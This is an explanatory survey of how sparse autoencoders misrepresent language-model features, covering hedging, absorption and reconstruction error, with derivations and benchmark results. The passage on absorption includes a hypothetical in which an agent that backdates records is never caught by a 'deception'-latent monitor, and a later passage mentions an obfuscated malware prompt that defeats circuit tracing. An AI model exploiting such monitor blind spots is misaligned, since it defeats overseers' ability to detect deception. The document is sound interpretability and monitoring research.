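To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They measured how much of the change in the old latents lay along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the amount expected along random directions. In Gemma-2-2b, hedging was far worse at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as dictionaries widened but did not reach zero in any dictionary tested, even at 65,536 latents. Since even the widest dictionaries seem to miss features, and most features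 probably correlate with others, the researchers expect some hedging in nearly every dictionary. Splitting and absorption both grow with width, but narrowing a dictionary to avoid them makes hedging worse.

Mixed latents may not all be errors, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a model may itself merge correlated features into one direction. A mixed latent would then describe the model correctly, even though it doesn't match a person's list of separate concepts. Researchers can't tell from the dictionary's reconstruction alone whether the model merged the features, so they need other evidence about how the model represents them.

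A badly chosen L0 also mixes features. If 20 features are typically present and only 10 latents may be active, training favors latents that each cover several features that occur together. If far more than 20 may be active, the trained dictionary can rebuild the activation from arbitrary combinations that correspond to no feature. Shi and colleagues describe research that found both kinds of mixture and concluded that L0 is too low in many commonly used dictionaries. In the hedging experiments, though, L0 mattered much less than width.

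For a real model nobody knows the right L0, and there may not be a single best value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activations with correlated and hierarchical features, and found that L0 controls a trade-off between precision (how often a feature is present when its latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). Shi and colleagues report related tests in which the L0 that gave the most accurate directions was not the one that made latents active at the right times. Labelling features well and detecting them reliably might therefore require different dictionaries.

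### Are latents basic units?

An incomplete dictionary could still consist of genuine parts, and widening it would then gradually fill in a fixed list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by looking for units that are unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further).

The first test inserts latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one trained on the same GPT-2 activations. Latents whose directions resembled nothing in the narrower dictionary usually improved its reconstruction. Adding all of them cut the squared error by about 10%, so the narrower dictionary had been missing information, not just representing it more coarsely. Latents that closely resembled existing ones usually made the reconstruction worse, because both then contributed the same information. They worked only as replacements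 for the old latents. Some resembled several old latents at once, which suggests that widening can combine concepts as well as divide them.

A simple example shows why training a wider dictionary would combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six features at right angles. A narrow dictionary can have one latent for each feature, so a blue square activates "blue" and "square", both at strength 1. A wider dictionary can have nine latents, one for each pairing of colour and shape. A single "blue square" latent then reconstructs the same activation at strength 1.41. The sparsity penalty is proportional to the total strength, which falls from 2 to 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the wider one has the lower loss, even though the model has no separate feature for blue squares.

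In the second test, Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary. They trained another SAE, with 2,304 latents, to rebuild the directions of 49,152 latents in that dictionary. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, with about four of its own latents active at a time. For example, it broke down the direction of a latent for Einstein into parts that the researchers could label "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

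The evidence against atomic units is suggestive but has gaps. The second SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues note that it reconstructs directions and wasn't tested on the model's activations or behaviour, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 assembles Einstein from those parts. The first test also imposes a cutoff between new and familiar latents on a continuous range. The finding that narrower dictionaries omit information is better supported, because adding the missing latents directly reduced the error.

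### Different training runs

If latents were unique units, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values (set by the seed) should find the same ones. How many they share depends on the setup. As a control, Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different seeds, and 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. O'Neill and colleagues cite other researchers who found that dictionaries trained on the same model and data learned substantially different latents.

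Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that helps explain the disagreement. It estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run. The latents that reappeared accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Those that did not reappear had weak effects individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As a group, however, they occupied a similar region of activation space from run to run. Different runs apparently capture much the same information but divide it among latents differently. A label for one of these latents may therefore have no equivalent in the next run, even though both dictionaries contain the information behind it.

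### Curved features

Some properties don't fit the assumption that each feature is a single direction. Shi and colleagues report that in several models the days of the week lie on a circle, in order, so that Sunday is next to Monday. Two numbers are enough to locate any point on a circle. A dictionary could therefore capture all seven days with a few latents that span the circle's plane, or with a separate latent for each stretch of the curve.

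In experiments with five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B, dictionaries covered such curves piece by piece. Explained variance kept rising as more latents were included, far past the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Individual latents were active around one position on the curve and faded with distance from it. On the curve for years, most dictionaries had some latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits.

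A curve like this uses up latents that could have gone to other concepts, and their labels hide its structure. An explainer with latents called "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" can report which day the model represents, but the labels don't show that the days form a cycle, or that the model might add two days by moving around it. It remains an open question whether the circle is the real unit of representation, because compressing twelve separate but correlated month features produces a similar circle.

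### One activation, two explanations

The sentence about the inspector shows how these effects change an explanation. At "desk", the model represents bridges at strength 3, approval at strength 2 and dishonesty at strength 1. The narrow dictionary below has no latent for dishonesty, and its "approval" latent is the hedged one from earlier. The wide dictionary has a latent that combines approval and dishonesty in a two-to-one ratio, which a labelling model called "rubber-stamping". For simplicity, neither dictionary has offsets.

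| | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | Bridges (3.00), approval (2.20) | Bridges (3.00), rubber-stamping (2.24) |
| Squared error | 0.14 | 0 |
| Explained variance, if the mean activation is zero | 99% | 100% |
| Explanation | "The model represents bridges and approval." | "The model represents bridges and rubber-stamping." |

The two dictionaries have almost the same reconstruction score, but only the second explanation would worry a reader. The narrow dictionary's reconstruction contains 0.64 of the dishonesty, although its label omits dishonesty.

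The wide dictionary could be worse for a different question, such as how often the model represents dishonesty of any kind. It may have separate latents for rubber-stamping, forged signatures and false alibis but none for dishonesty itself, so an analyst would have to find all of them. Each kind is also rarer than dishonesty in general, so by the frequency rule some kinds would have no latent.

One reply is that dictionaries are still useful, because "approval" and "rubber-stamping" both describe the inspector accurately, at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task. Benchmark results give this advice some support, because widening a dictionary improves some scores and worsens others.

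The reply is convincing when the analyst knows the question in advance and can check which dictionary width to use. It is less convincing when the explanation is meant to reveal something unexpected, because an analyst who reads "bridges and approval" next to a score of 99% has no particular reason to try a wider dictionary.

Matryoshka SAEs consist of several nested dictionaries trained together, so researchers don't have to choose a single width. The first group of latents must reconstruct the activation alone, the first and second groups must reconstruct it together, and so on. This encourages earlier groups to learn general concepts and later groups to learn specific ones. But the inner groups are in effect very narrow dictionaries, and Chanin and colleagues found that hedging affects them more. They could reduce the problem by adjusting each level's weight in the loss, but they could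 not remove it.

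## How can a dictionary entry stay silent when its concept is present?

The wide dictionary's explanation of the inspector's sentence listed bridges and rubber-stamping but not approval, although the model represented approval at strength 2. The dictionary might still contain a latent labeled "approval" that was inactive on this sentence. An analyst who looked it up would see a strength of zero and could conclude that nobody had approved anything.

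Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this fault feature absorption. A general latent is active on most cases of its concept but inactive on some, where a more specific latent represents the general concept along with its own. If a general latent splits completely, an analyst can notice that the dictionary has no entry for the concept. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and its label looks right. The researchers found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

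### Why training favors the gap

Their derivation needs only two features. Let feature 1 be approval and feature 2 be dishonesty, at right angles to each other, each with strength 1 when present. Dishonesty occurs only with approval. Write f₁ and f₂ for the two directions. The dictionary has two latents and no offsets, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

encoder row 1 = f₁ − δf₂, decoder column 1 = f₁

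encoder row 2 = f₂, decoder column 2 = f₂ + δf₁

At δ = 0, each latent matches one feature. As δ grows, latent 1 responds less to dishonest approval, and latent 2's direction includes more approval.

An honest approval gives the activation f₁. Latent 1 then has strength 1, latent 2 has strength 0, and the decoder returns f₁. A dishonest approval gives f₁ + f₂. Latent 1 has strength 1 − δ, latent 2 has strength 1, and the decoder returns

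(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, and only the sparsity penalty distinguishes one δ from another. If p₁₁ is the probability of a dishonest approval and p₁₀ that of an honest one, the expected total strength is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Suppose that 5% of activations contain a dishonest approval and 15% an honest one.

| δ | Latent 1 on honest approval | Latent 1 on dishonest approval | Latent 2 on dishonest approval | Expected total strength |
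|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |

The complete gap has the lowest loss in the table, so training favors it. But the derivation compares only dictionaries of this form. Some other arrangement of weights might have a lower loss, so the derivation doesn't prove that every optimal dictionary has absorption.

The construction also lets latent 2's direction grow longer than 1, which standard training forbids. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which all directions have length 1. In the example, latent 2 then needs a strength of 1.41 at δ = 1, and the expected total falls from 0.250 to 0.221 instead of 0.200. The paper's argument extends to designs that limit the number of active latents, because full absorption represents a dishonest approval with one latent instead of two, and the SAE can use the other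 for something else.

SAEs learn this solution in training even when nothing forces the weights into that form. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on artificial activations made from four features. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent, but it learned the absorbed arrangement when one feature occurred only with another.

The general feature's latent often weakens without going completely silent. In a variant where the general feature's strength varied around 1, its latent fell to only 0.22 when both features were at 1, and to zero when the general feature weakened to 0.75. The effect doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In another variant, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both were present. This variant is closer to real conditions, since dishonesty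 occurs without approval in real text.

Absorption is a case of the naming limit, because the code loses no information. In the two-feature construction, the strength of approval always equals latent 1 plus δ times latent 2. A probe trained on both latents could learn this sum, but a reader can't work it out from latent 1 and its label alone.

### The word "short"

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept whose presence nobody disputes, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples and then asked it for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activations at the new word, then searched Google's public dictionaries for the latent whose encoder row was closest in direction to the probe.

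In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3, one latent appeared to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of a possible 1. No dictionary in the study matched the probes. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0.

The S latent was inactive on "short", even though the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Instead, a latent for forms of "short" was active. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it was active at about five times the S latent's usual strength, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

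To test whether the model used this information, the researchers ablated one latent at a time by setting it to zero, and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average of the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this measure by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the component along the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. The information that "short" begins with S was therefore in a latent that any sensible labelling method would call "the word 'short'".

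To count such cases, the researchers first found all the latents that together detected a letter, so that they would not count a harmless split into upper and lower case as a fault. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly while all these latents were inactive. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect in the ablation and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. It was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries and varied greatly from letter to letter.

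This count is probably too low because it leaves out words on which the main latent is only weakly active and words for which several latents share the absorbed information. The counting method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model will answer, so removing a latent at the original word has no effect.

*SAEBench* replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. For each word where the main latents fall short of the probe's reading, let M be their contribution along the probe's direction and A the contribution of other latents. The score for that word is

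A / (A + M)

On "short", M is zero and the score is 1. If the main latent supplies a quarter of the total on a word, that word scores 0.75, although the original count would ignore it. But the revised score is less certain, because with the benchmark's default settings any other latent that points even slightly along the probe's direction adds to A, with no check that the model uses it. The original count and the revised score both cover only one kind of concept, so neither measures how often a latent for something like dishonesty has gaps.

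### Why the strongest examples hide the gap

The examples given to a labelling model for the S latent are words beginning with S. "Short" is missing because the latent is inactive there, and a list of "sun", "seven" and "sailor" gives no sign of an exception. To find one, an analyst has to gather texts that contain the concept and look for those on which the latent is inactive. Chanin and colleagues note that most studies of latents had looked mainly at the examples that activated them most strongly, and that several of the more rigorous studies had measured only precision.

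Automatic scoring of labels doesn't reliably catch the problem. Absorption lowers a label's score only if the test includes an absorbed case, and a handful of random excerpts will almost never include one when the concept is rare.

Absorption is a serious weakness in a monitor that watches one latent. Suppose a safety team runs an alarm on a latent labelled "deception". Of 1,000 deceptive episodes, 50 involve backdated inspection records, and the "deception" latent stays silent in those cases because a latent for backdated records has absorbed deception. The alarm catches the other 950, a recall of 95%. If the misses were random, an agent that backdated ten records would almost certainly be caught at least once, but with absorption it is never caught, however many records it backdates. The monitor's measured recall would be 100% on a test set that contained no backdated records.

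Lowering the alarm threshold helps when the latent is weakly active, but not when it is at zero. The team could also watch the "backdated records" latent if it knew to look for it. Chanin and colleagues warn that the number of latents needed to account for a behavior may be much larger than expected.

Attempts to change a model through its latents can be just as patchy. In one experiment, switching off the latent for a word's real first letter and switching on the latent for another letter changed some words completely and others not at all, as one would expect if the letter were sometimes stored elsewhere in the dictionary.

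### Absorption grows with width

SAEBench trained seven SAE designs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption worsened with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka, which uses nested dictionaries. Reconstruction and the scores for automatic labels generally improved with width. A researcher who chose a dictionary by those two measures would therefore tend to choose one with more absorption.

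The extra latents explain this trend. A narrow dictionary has no latent for "short", so its S latent has to be active on that word. When a wider dictionary has one, the S latent can stay inactive, which reduces the number of active latents. Raising L0 reduced absorption, as the derivation would suggest, because a looser limit leaves more room for a second active latent.

Two things limit the conclusions we can draw from this comparison. All the dictionaries were trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the wider ones had fewer tokens per latent. The pattern was also substantially different in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The researchers attribute this difference to the smaller model having learned concepts such as spelling less well, since the test assumes that a model has learned them.

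### Designs that keep the general latent active

The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE also help prevent absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train these dictionaries on the sum of their separate reconstruction errors, so latents found only in the larger dictionaries cannot make up for what a smaller one fails to reconstruct.

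In the two-feature construction, suppose the approval latent is in the inner group and the other latent is in the outer group. On a dishonest approval, the inner group can reconstruct only (1 − δ)f₁, so its squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption therefore adds p₁₁δ² to the average loss but reduces the sparsity penalty by λp₁₁δ if that penalty applies once. The total loss is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the approval latent keeps 95% of its strength on dishonest approvals, whereas an ordinary SAE would push it to zero.

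Bussmann and colleagues saw the same difference in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had the specific latents and a general one without the gaps. The team also compared 65,536-latent dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK, a design that fixes the average number of active latents, as the baseline. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

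| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The nested errors added about 50% to the training time. Outside the spelling task, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs on artificial activations with known features and found that Matryoshka latents matched the true features best, despite poor explained variance. Their advantage shrank at low L0, apparently because many latents were never active. Google used the approach in Gemma Scope 2, its dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes these dictionaries as trained with an additional Matryoshka loss.

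Matryoshka training does not fix other faults, including hedging in narrow inner dictionaries. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the latents can still be redundant and that different training runs may not produce the same useful ones.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the hierarchy an explicit rule. Each specific latent has an assigned parent, and its strength becomes zero whenever the parent is inactive. This excludes δ = 1 in the construction above, since latent 2 could then never be active on a dishonest approval. The rule alone would still allow δ = 0.99, so the design also requires each level, together with the more general levels, to reconstruct the activation. The training procedure periodically moves unused latents to parents that need more of them.

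On GPT-2, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. But their rigid structure left more latents permanently inactive than other designs.

Jin and colleagues keep a single flat dictionary and change the penalty. The usual penalty treats each activation separately. Theirs, called consistency regularization, measures how strongly each latent is active across a whole batch of activations by taking the square root of the sum of its squared strengths.

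In a batch with 15 honest approvals and 5 dishonest ones, with every direction kept at length 1, full absorption lowers the ordinary sum of strengths from 25 to 22.1. It raises the sum of the two batch measures from √20 + √5 = 6.71 to √15 + √10 = 7.04. The new penalty multiplies this second sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two latents' directions. Latents at right angles add no penalty, so it does not push training to merge unrelated concepts. In this example, the weighted sum is 0 without absorption, 1.3 at δ = 0.5 and 3.5 at δ = 1.

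With 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the penalty reduced absorption relative to BatchTopK without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption, but their reconstructions preserved the model's predictions less well. The formal guarantee depends on a condition about the relative strength of the two latents, and this condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs checked. The penalty may also suppress distinct features that have similar directions.

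### Does the model itself store the exceptions?

All these remedies are based on the assumption that the gap is the dictionary's mistake. But if the model stores its concepts with the same exceptions, as it might, an absorbed latent would describe the model correctly. If any set of examples can be a concept, as Zhang and colleagues assume, "words beginning with S, except 'short'" is as legitimate as "words beginning with S". Shi and colleagues stress that deciding which of the two the model uses requires a reference outside the dictionary.

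The spelling study used as its reference a probe trained to find one direction shared by all S words. Such a probe could find a common direction even if the model never used one. The second ablation is better evidence that the model does use one. Removing only the probe's direction from the "short" latent eliminated the latent's effect on the model's answer, so the model apparently uses the same direction for "short" as for other S words, and the exception comes from the dictionary. But the study describes this test for only one word, and the absorption rate doesn't require it.

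Work on categories also suggests that models still represent the general concept when they represent a specific one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds on earlier findings that a model represents "dog" by one direction and the breeds by points in a small additional space. If so, an activation that represents a corgi also represents a dog, and a "dog" latent that is inactive on corgis misrepresents the model.

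A model could represent white lies, forged signatures and backdated records without any direction common to all three forms of dishonesty. A dictionary design that requires general latents might then produce one that corresponds to nothing in the model. Cao and colleagues found that a latent can pass the formal test for being another latent's parent even when the two share no meaning. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for expressions of time was weakly active whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" was active.

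The monitor on the "deception" latent misses backdated records under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which one is correct. If the model represents deception in those cases, a better dictionary can restore the missing activity. If it doesn't, the label is too broad, and the team needs a separate detector for backdated records. An ablation like the one on "short" could help determine which explanation is correct if the team already has examples of the cases its monitor misses.

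## What is in the part a dictionary fails to reconstruct?

When one latent absorbs another's concept, the concept is still somewhere in the code. The reconstruction error never enters the code, so an explainer that reads only latents can't report anything about it. In the first bridge example, most of the error was dishonesty, which had no latent, and the rest came from the offsets, which hid no concept. Nobody can separate a real model's error into these parts, so researchers have had to study what the error contains indirectly.

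### Three measurements called dark matter

Researchers often call the error "dark matter", but Shi and colleagues point out that the name covers three measurements. The most common is the share of the variation in activations that a dictionary doesn't explain. The other two come from circuit tracing, a method that follows a model's computation on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with a transcoder and drew graphs of how its latents affect one another and the next word. They measured how much of the influence on that word came from the transcoder's errors. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, and estimated how often a graph gave them satisfying insight.

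| Measurement | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Size of the part missing from the MLP outputs | 11.5% in the 18-layer model, 21.7% in Haiku |
| Influence through errors | Share of the influence on the next word that traces back to errors | 39% in the 18-layer model |
| Prompts without a satisfying account | The researchers' own judgement of the graphs | About three-quarters of the prompts tried on Haiku |

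One transcoder with 10 million latents produced both the 11.5% and the 39%, so a fairly small reconstruction error can carry a large share of the influence. Lindsey and colleagues call the figure for prompts difficult to quantify, and some graphs fail for reasons unrelated to reconstruction. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that is active after the correct option, but it could not show how the model identified that option, because that step depends on attention. The figure therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of Haiku's computation is in the error.

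### Predicting the error from the activation

If the error were random noise, the activation would not help predict it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear map, which multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, could predict the error. They fitted one map for each of several hundred public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on 97,000 others.

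Depending on the dictionary, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, averaged over the activation's dimensions. This does not seem to be only because SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, by about 10% in the Gemma dictionaries. If the map were just predicting a small copy of the activation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual similarity was about 0.5.

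Predicting only the squared length of the error was easier. A linear probe on the activation accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in squared length, far more than a probe given only the current token, the number of active latents or the activation's length, except in the first few layers.

Missing features would explain this result. Suppose a dictionary lacks latents for forgery and dishonesty, whose directions are at right angles. Forgery has strength 3 when present, and dishonesty has strength 1. The squared length of the error is then 9 when only forgery is present, 1 when only dishonesty is present and 10 when both are. A linear probe that adds three times the reading along forgery to the reading along dishonesty gives exactly these values. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction would be less exact. As a check, Engels and colleagues used a linear probe to predict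 the squared length of the whole activation, and it did so almost perfectly.

The team then split each error into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear part, which is the rest. They trained a new SAE on each part, using errors from a dictionary for which the two parts were about equally large. The new SAEs left 54% of the linear error and 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained. Latent labels were also about 5 percentage points more accurate for the SAE trained on linear error. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a dictionary could still learn.

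The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When Shi and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. They caution that the names describe only what a linear map can predict, so nonlinear error need not come from features that the model represents nonlinearly, nor predictable error from features that anyone could interpret.

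### Wider dictionaries fail on the same text

Engels and colleagues predicted a wider dictionary's error on each token by multiplying a narrower dictionary's error on that token by a single constant. The predictions were good, although they worsened as the difference in width grew. In a later thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) reports that the poorly reconstructed tokens also stay largely the same when the sparsity changes.

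This makes a wider dictionary a poor check on a narrower one. When two dictionaries each reconstruct 10% of tokens badly, both would fail on only 1% of tokens if their failures were independent, but on 10% if they failed on the same tokens.

A wider dictionary apparently learns some of the missing features but leaves much the same remainder on each token, which may explain the overlap. On a sample of 100 tokens, linear error shrank as width grew, while nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. The averages for the middle layers of the two Gemma models followed this pattern at a fixed L0, though in other layers nonlinear error fell somewhat with width.

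For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 · d^(−0.317)

where d is the dictionary width. The constant 0.186 does not depend on width, and the other term shrinks as the dictionary grows.

| Width | Shrinking term | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 65,536 | 0.081 | 0.27 |
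| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.22 |
| 16,777,216 (extrapolated) | 0.014 | 0.20 |

Halving the part of the reconstruction error that shrinks as the dictionary grows takes about nine times as many latents. At a million latents, the constant part makes up 85% of the remaining error, so adding more latents would reduce the error only slightly.

However, the constant of 0.186 is an extrapolation from the fitted curve, which approaches that error only at widths far beyond those tested. A curve that kept falling very slowly might look much the same over the measured range. The constant also applies to only one layer, one L0 and one family of dictionaries.

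In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already found that a power law plus a constant fits reconstruction error best. They suggested that this was due to an unstructured component in the activations. To test how SAEs perform on such a component, they trained some on random Gaussian data. According to Shi and colleagues, the exponent for width was about −0.26 on GPT-2 activations and only −0.04 on the random data. Doubling the width therefore removes about 16% of the part of the error that shrinks with width in GPT-2, but about 3% in random data. The error from a random component in real activations would thus look almost constant as width increases. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that such a component exists. No one has derived the constant from the theory of superposition.

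### Error nodes in circuit graphs

A researcher cannot tell from a constant error of 19% or 22% which explanations it makes unreliable. Circuit graphs show this more directly, because each graph contains the errors that affected one particular answer.

Ameisen and colleagues mainly used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When this transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers, the most likely next word matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. The terms that correct the transcoder's errors on a given prompt appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs, so an analyst who traces an answer back to one can't trace it any further.

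The 39% in the first table comes from the replacement score, which is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at the words of the prompt and not at an error node. To compute it, the researchers take the absolute value of every connection in the graph and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its connections. The score averaged 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder, so the other 39% of the influence started at error nodes. It averaged 0.37 for ordinary per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents.

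A second measure, the completeness score, is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from something other than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The two designs scored almost the same, at 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the ordinary ones. Path length explains why they differed more on the first measure. Paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. If 80% of the input is free of error at every step, about 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 of the influence on a path of 2.3 steps is free of error. The same calculation for the ordinary transcoders gives 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. These rough estimates are close to the measured scores, so most of the cross-layer advantage seems to come from having fewer steps rather than smaller errors at each step.

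An explanation with fewer steps is better only if the model really takes fewer steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into latents at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues also observed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph hides completely. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful …* describes a toy model known to compute in several steps. A cross-layer transcoder rewrote this process as a sum of one-step computations, and common sparsity penalties encouraged the rewriting. A higher replacement score can therefore come with a less accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

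Some prompts produce more error than others. In one case, Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the latents related to refusal. This did not surprise them, since the prompt was unlike the transcoder's training text. But the failure matters because people who try to misuse a model often write unusual prompts.

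Missing latents also make negative findings hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku often chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line ending in that word. Latents for the planned word appeared in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no latent for the word.

### Removing the errors

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE errors matter by removing them and measuring what the model could still do. *Sparse Feature Circuits* builds graphs from separate SAEs for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. The tasks included choosing a verb that agrees with "girls" after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the error nodes in the residual stream disrupted the circuit far more than removing those in the attention and MLP outputs.

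*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report from an AI Safety Camp project, reproduces this finding on Gemma 2 2B and investigates the cause. The team scored faithfulness, which is 1 when a circuit alone does as well as the whole model and 0 when it does no better than if every node had its average value. They kept all the important latents but replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages in every layer except the last two, and faithfulness was 0.13. When they then restored about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.85.

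So most of the errors' influence on this task seems to pass through latents in the dictionaries of later layers. The errors in earlier layers may contain intermediate steps the model uses to compute a property such as "the subject is plural". An explanation that starts at layer 18 could include that property but not how the model computed it.

In the verb task, the error contains information about the subject. When the project's researchers took the error from a sentence with a plural subject and inserted it into a similar sentence with a singular one, the model leaned towards the plural verb. Removing errors may also do damage by pushing activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. A reader of the report suggested that this might be the only reason errors matter, which the verb result rules out for that task. But it could be part of the reason. Engels reports in the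 thesis that fine-tuning a model around a fixed SAE removes 30% to 55% of the extra prediction loss that the SAE causes, which would make sense if some of that loss came from unfamiliar inputs.

This evidence comes from one grammatical task in one small model. The model can also compensate for missing parts, so the effect of removing any single error is hard to interpret.

### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

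A dictionary can score well on explained variance by reconstructing whatever varies most, whether or not the model uses it. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) on the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model. After the first token, replacing the activation's value along this direction with values from other texts made no difference to the model's behaviour. An ordinary SAE nevertheless devoted 593 latents to this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output devoted two.

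Conversely, a component with little variance can have large effects on what a model says. Engels and colleagues mention research in which replacing activations with SAE reconstructions did more damage than random changes of the same size. Later work found no such difference when it compared the reconstructions with changes that moved one real activation toward another. The damage an error does thus depends on its direction as well as its size.

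Massive activations can make explained variance almost meaningless. These are extremely large values that early MLP layers write into a few dimensions at certain tokens. They draw attention to those tokens and often have little to do with what the text means. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. If w is this direction's share of the variance, then

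total unexplained share = w · (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) · (unexplained share elsewhere)

An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes, and the error in all other directions is weighted by only 1 − w. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The reported error therefore understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890.

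The bridge example can show the same effect. Its six-latent dictionary left a squared error of 1.08 out of 14, so it explained 92% of the variance. If we add a fifth number, 60, to the activation and a latent that reconstructs it exactly, the activation's squared length rises from 14 to 3,614 and the explained variance rises to 99.97%. The error is still 1.08, and dishonesty is still missing from the reconstruction.

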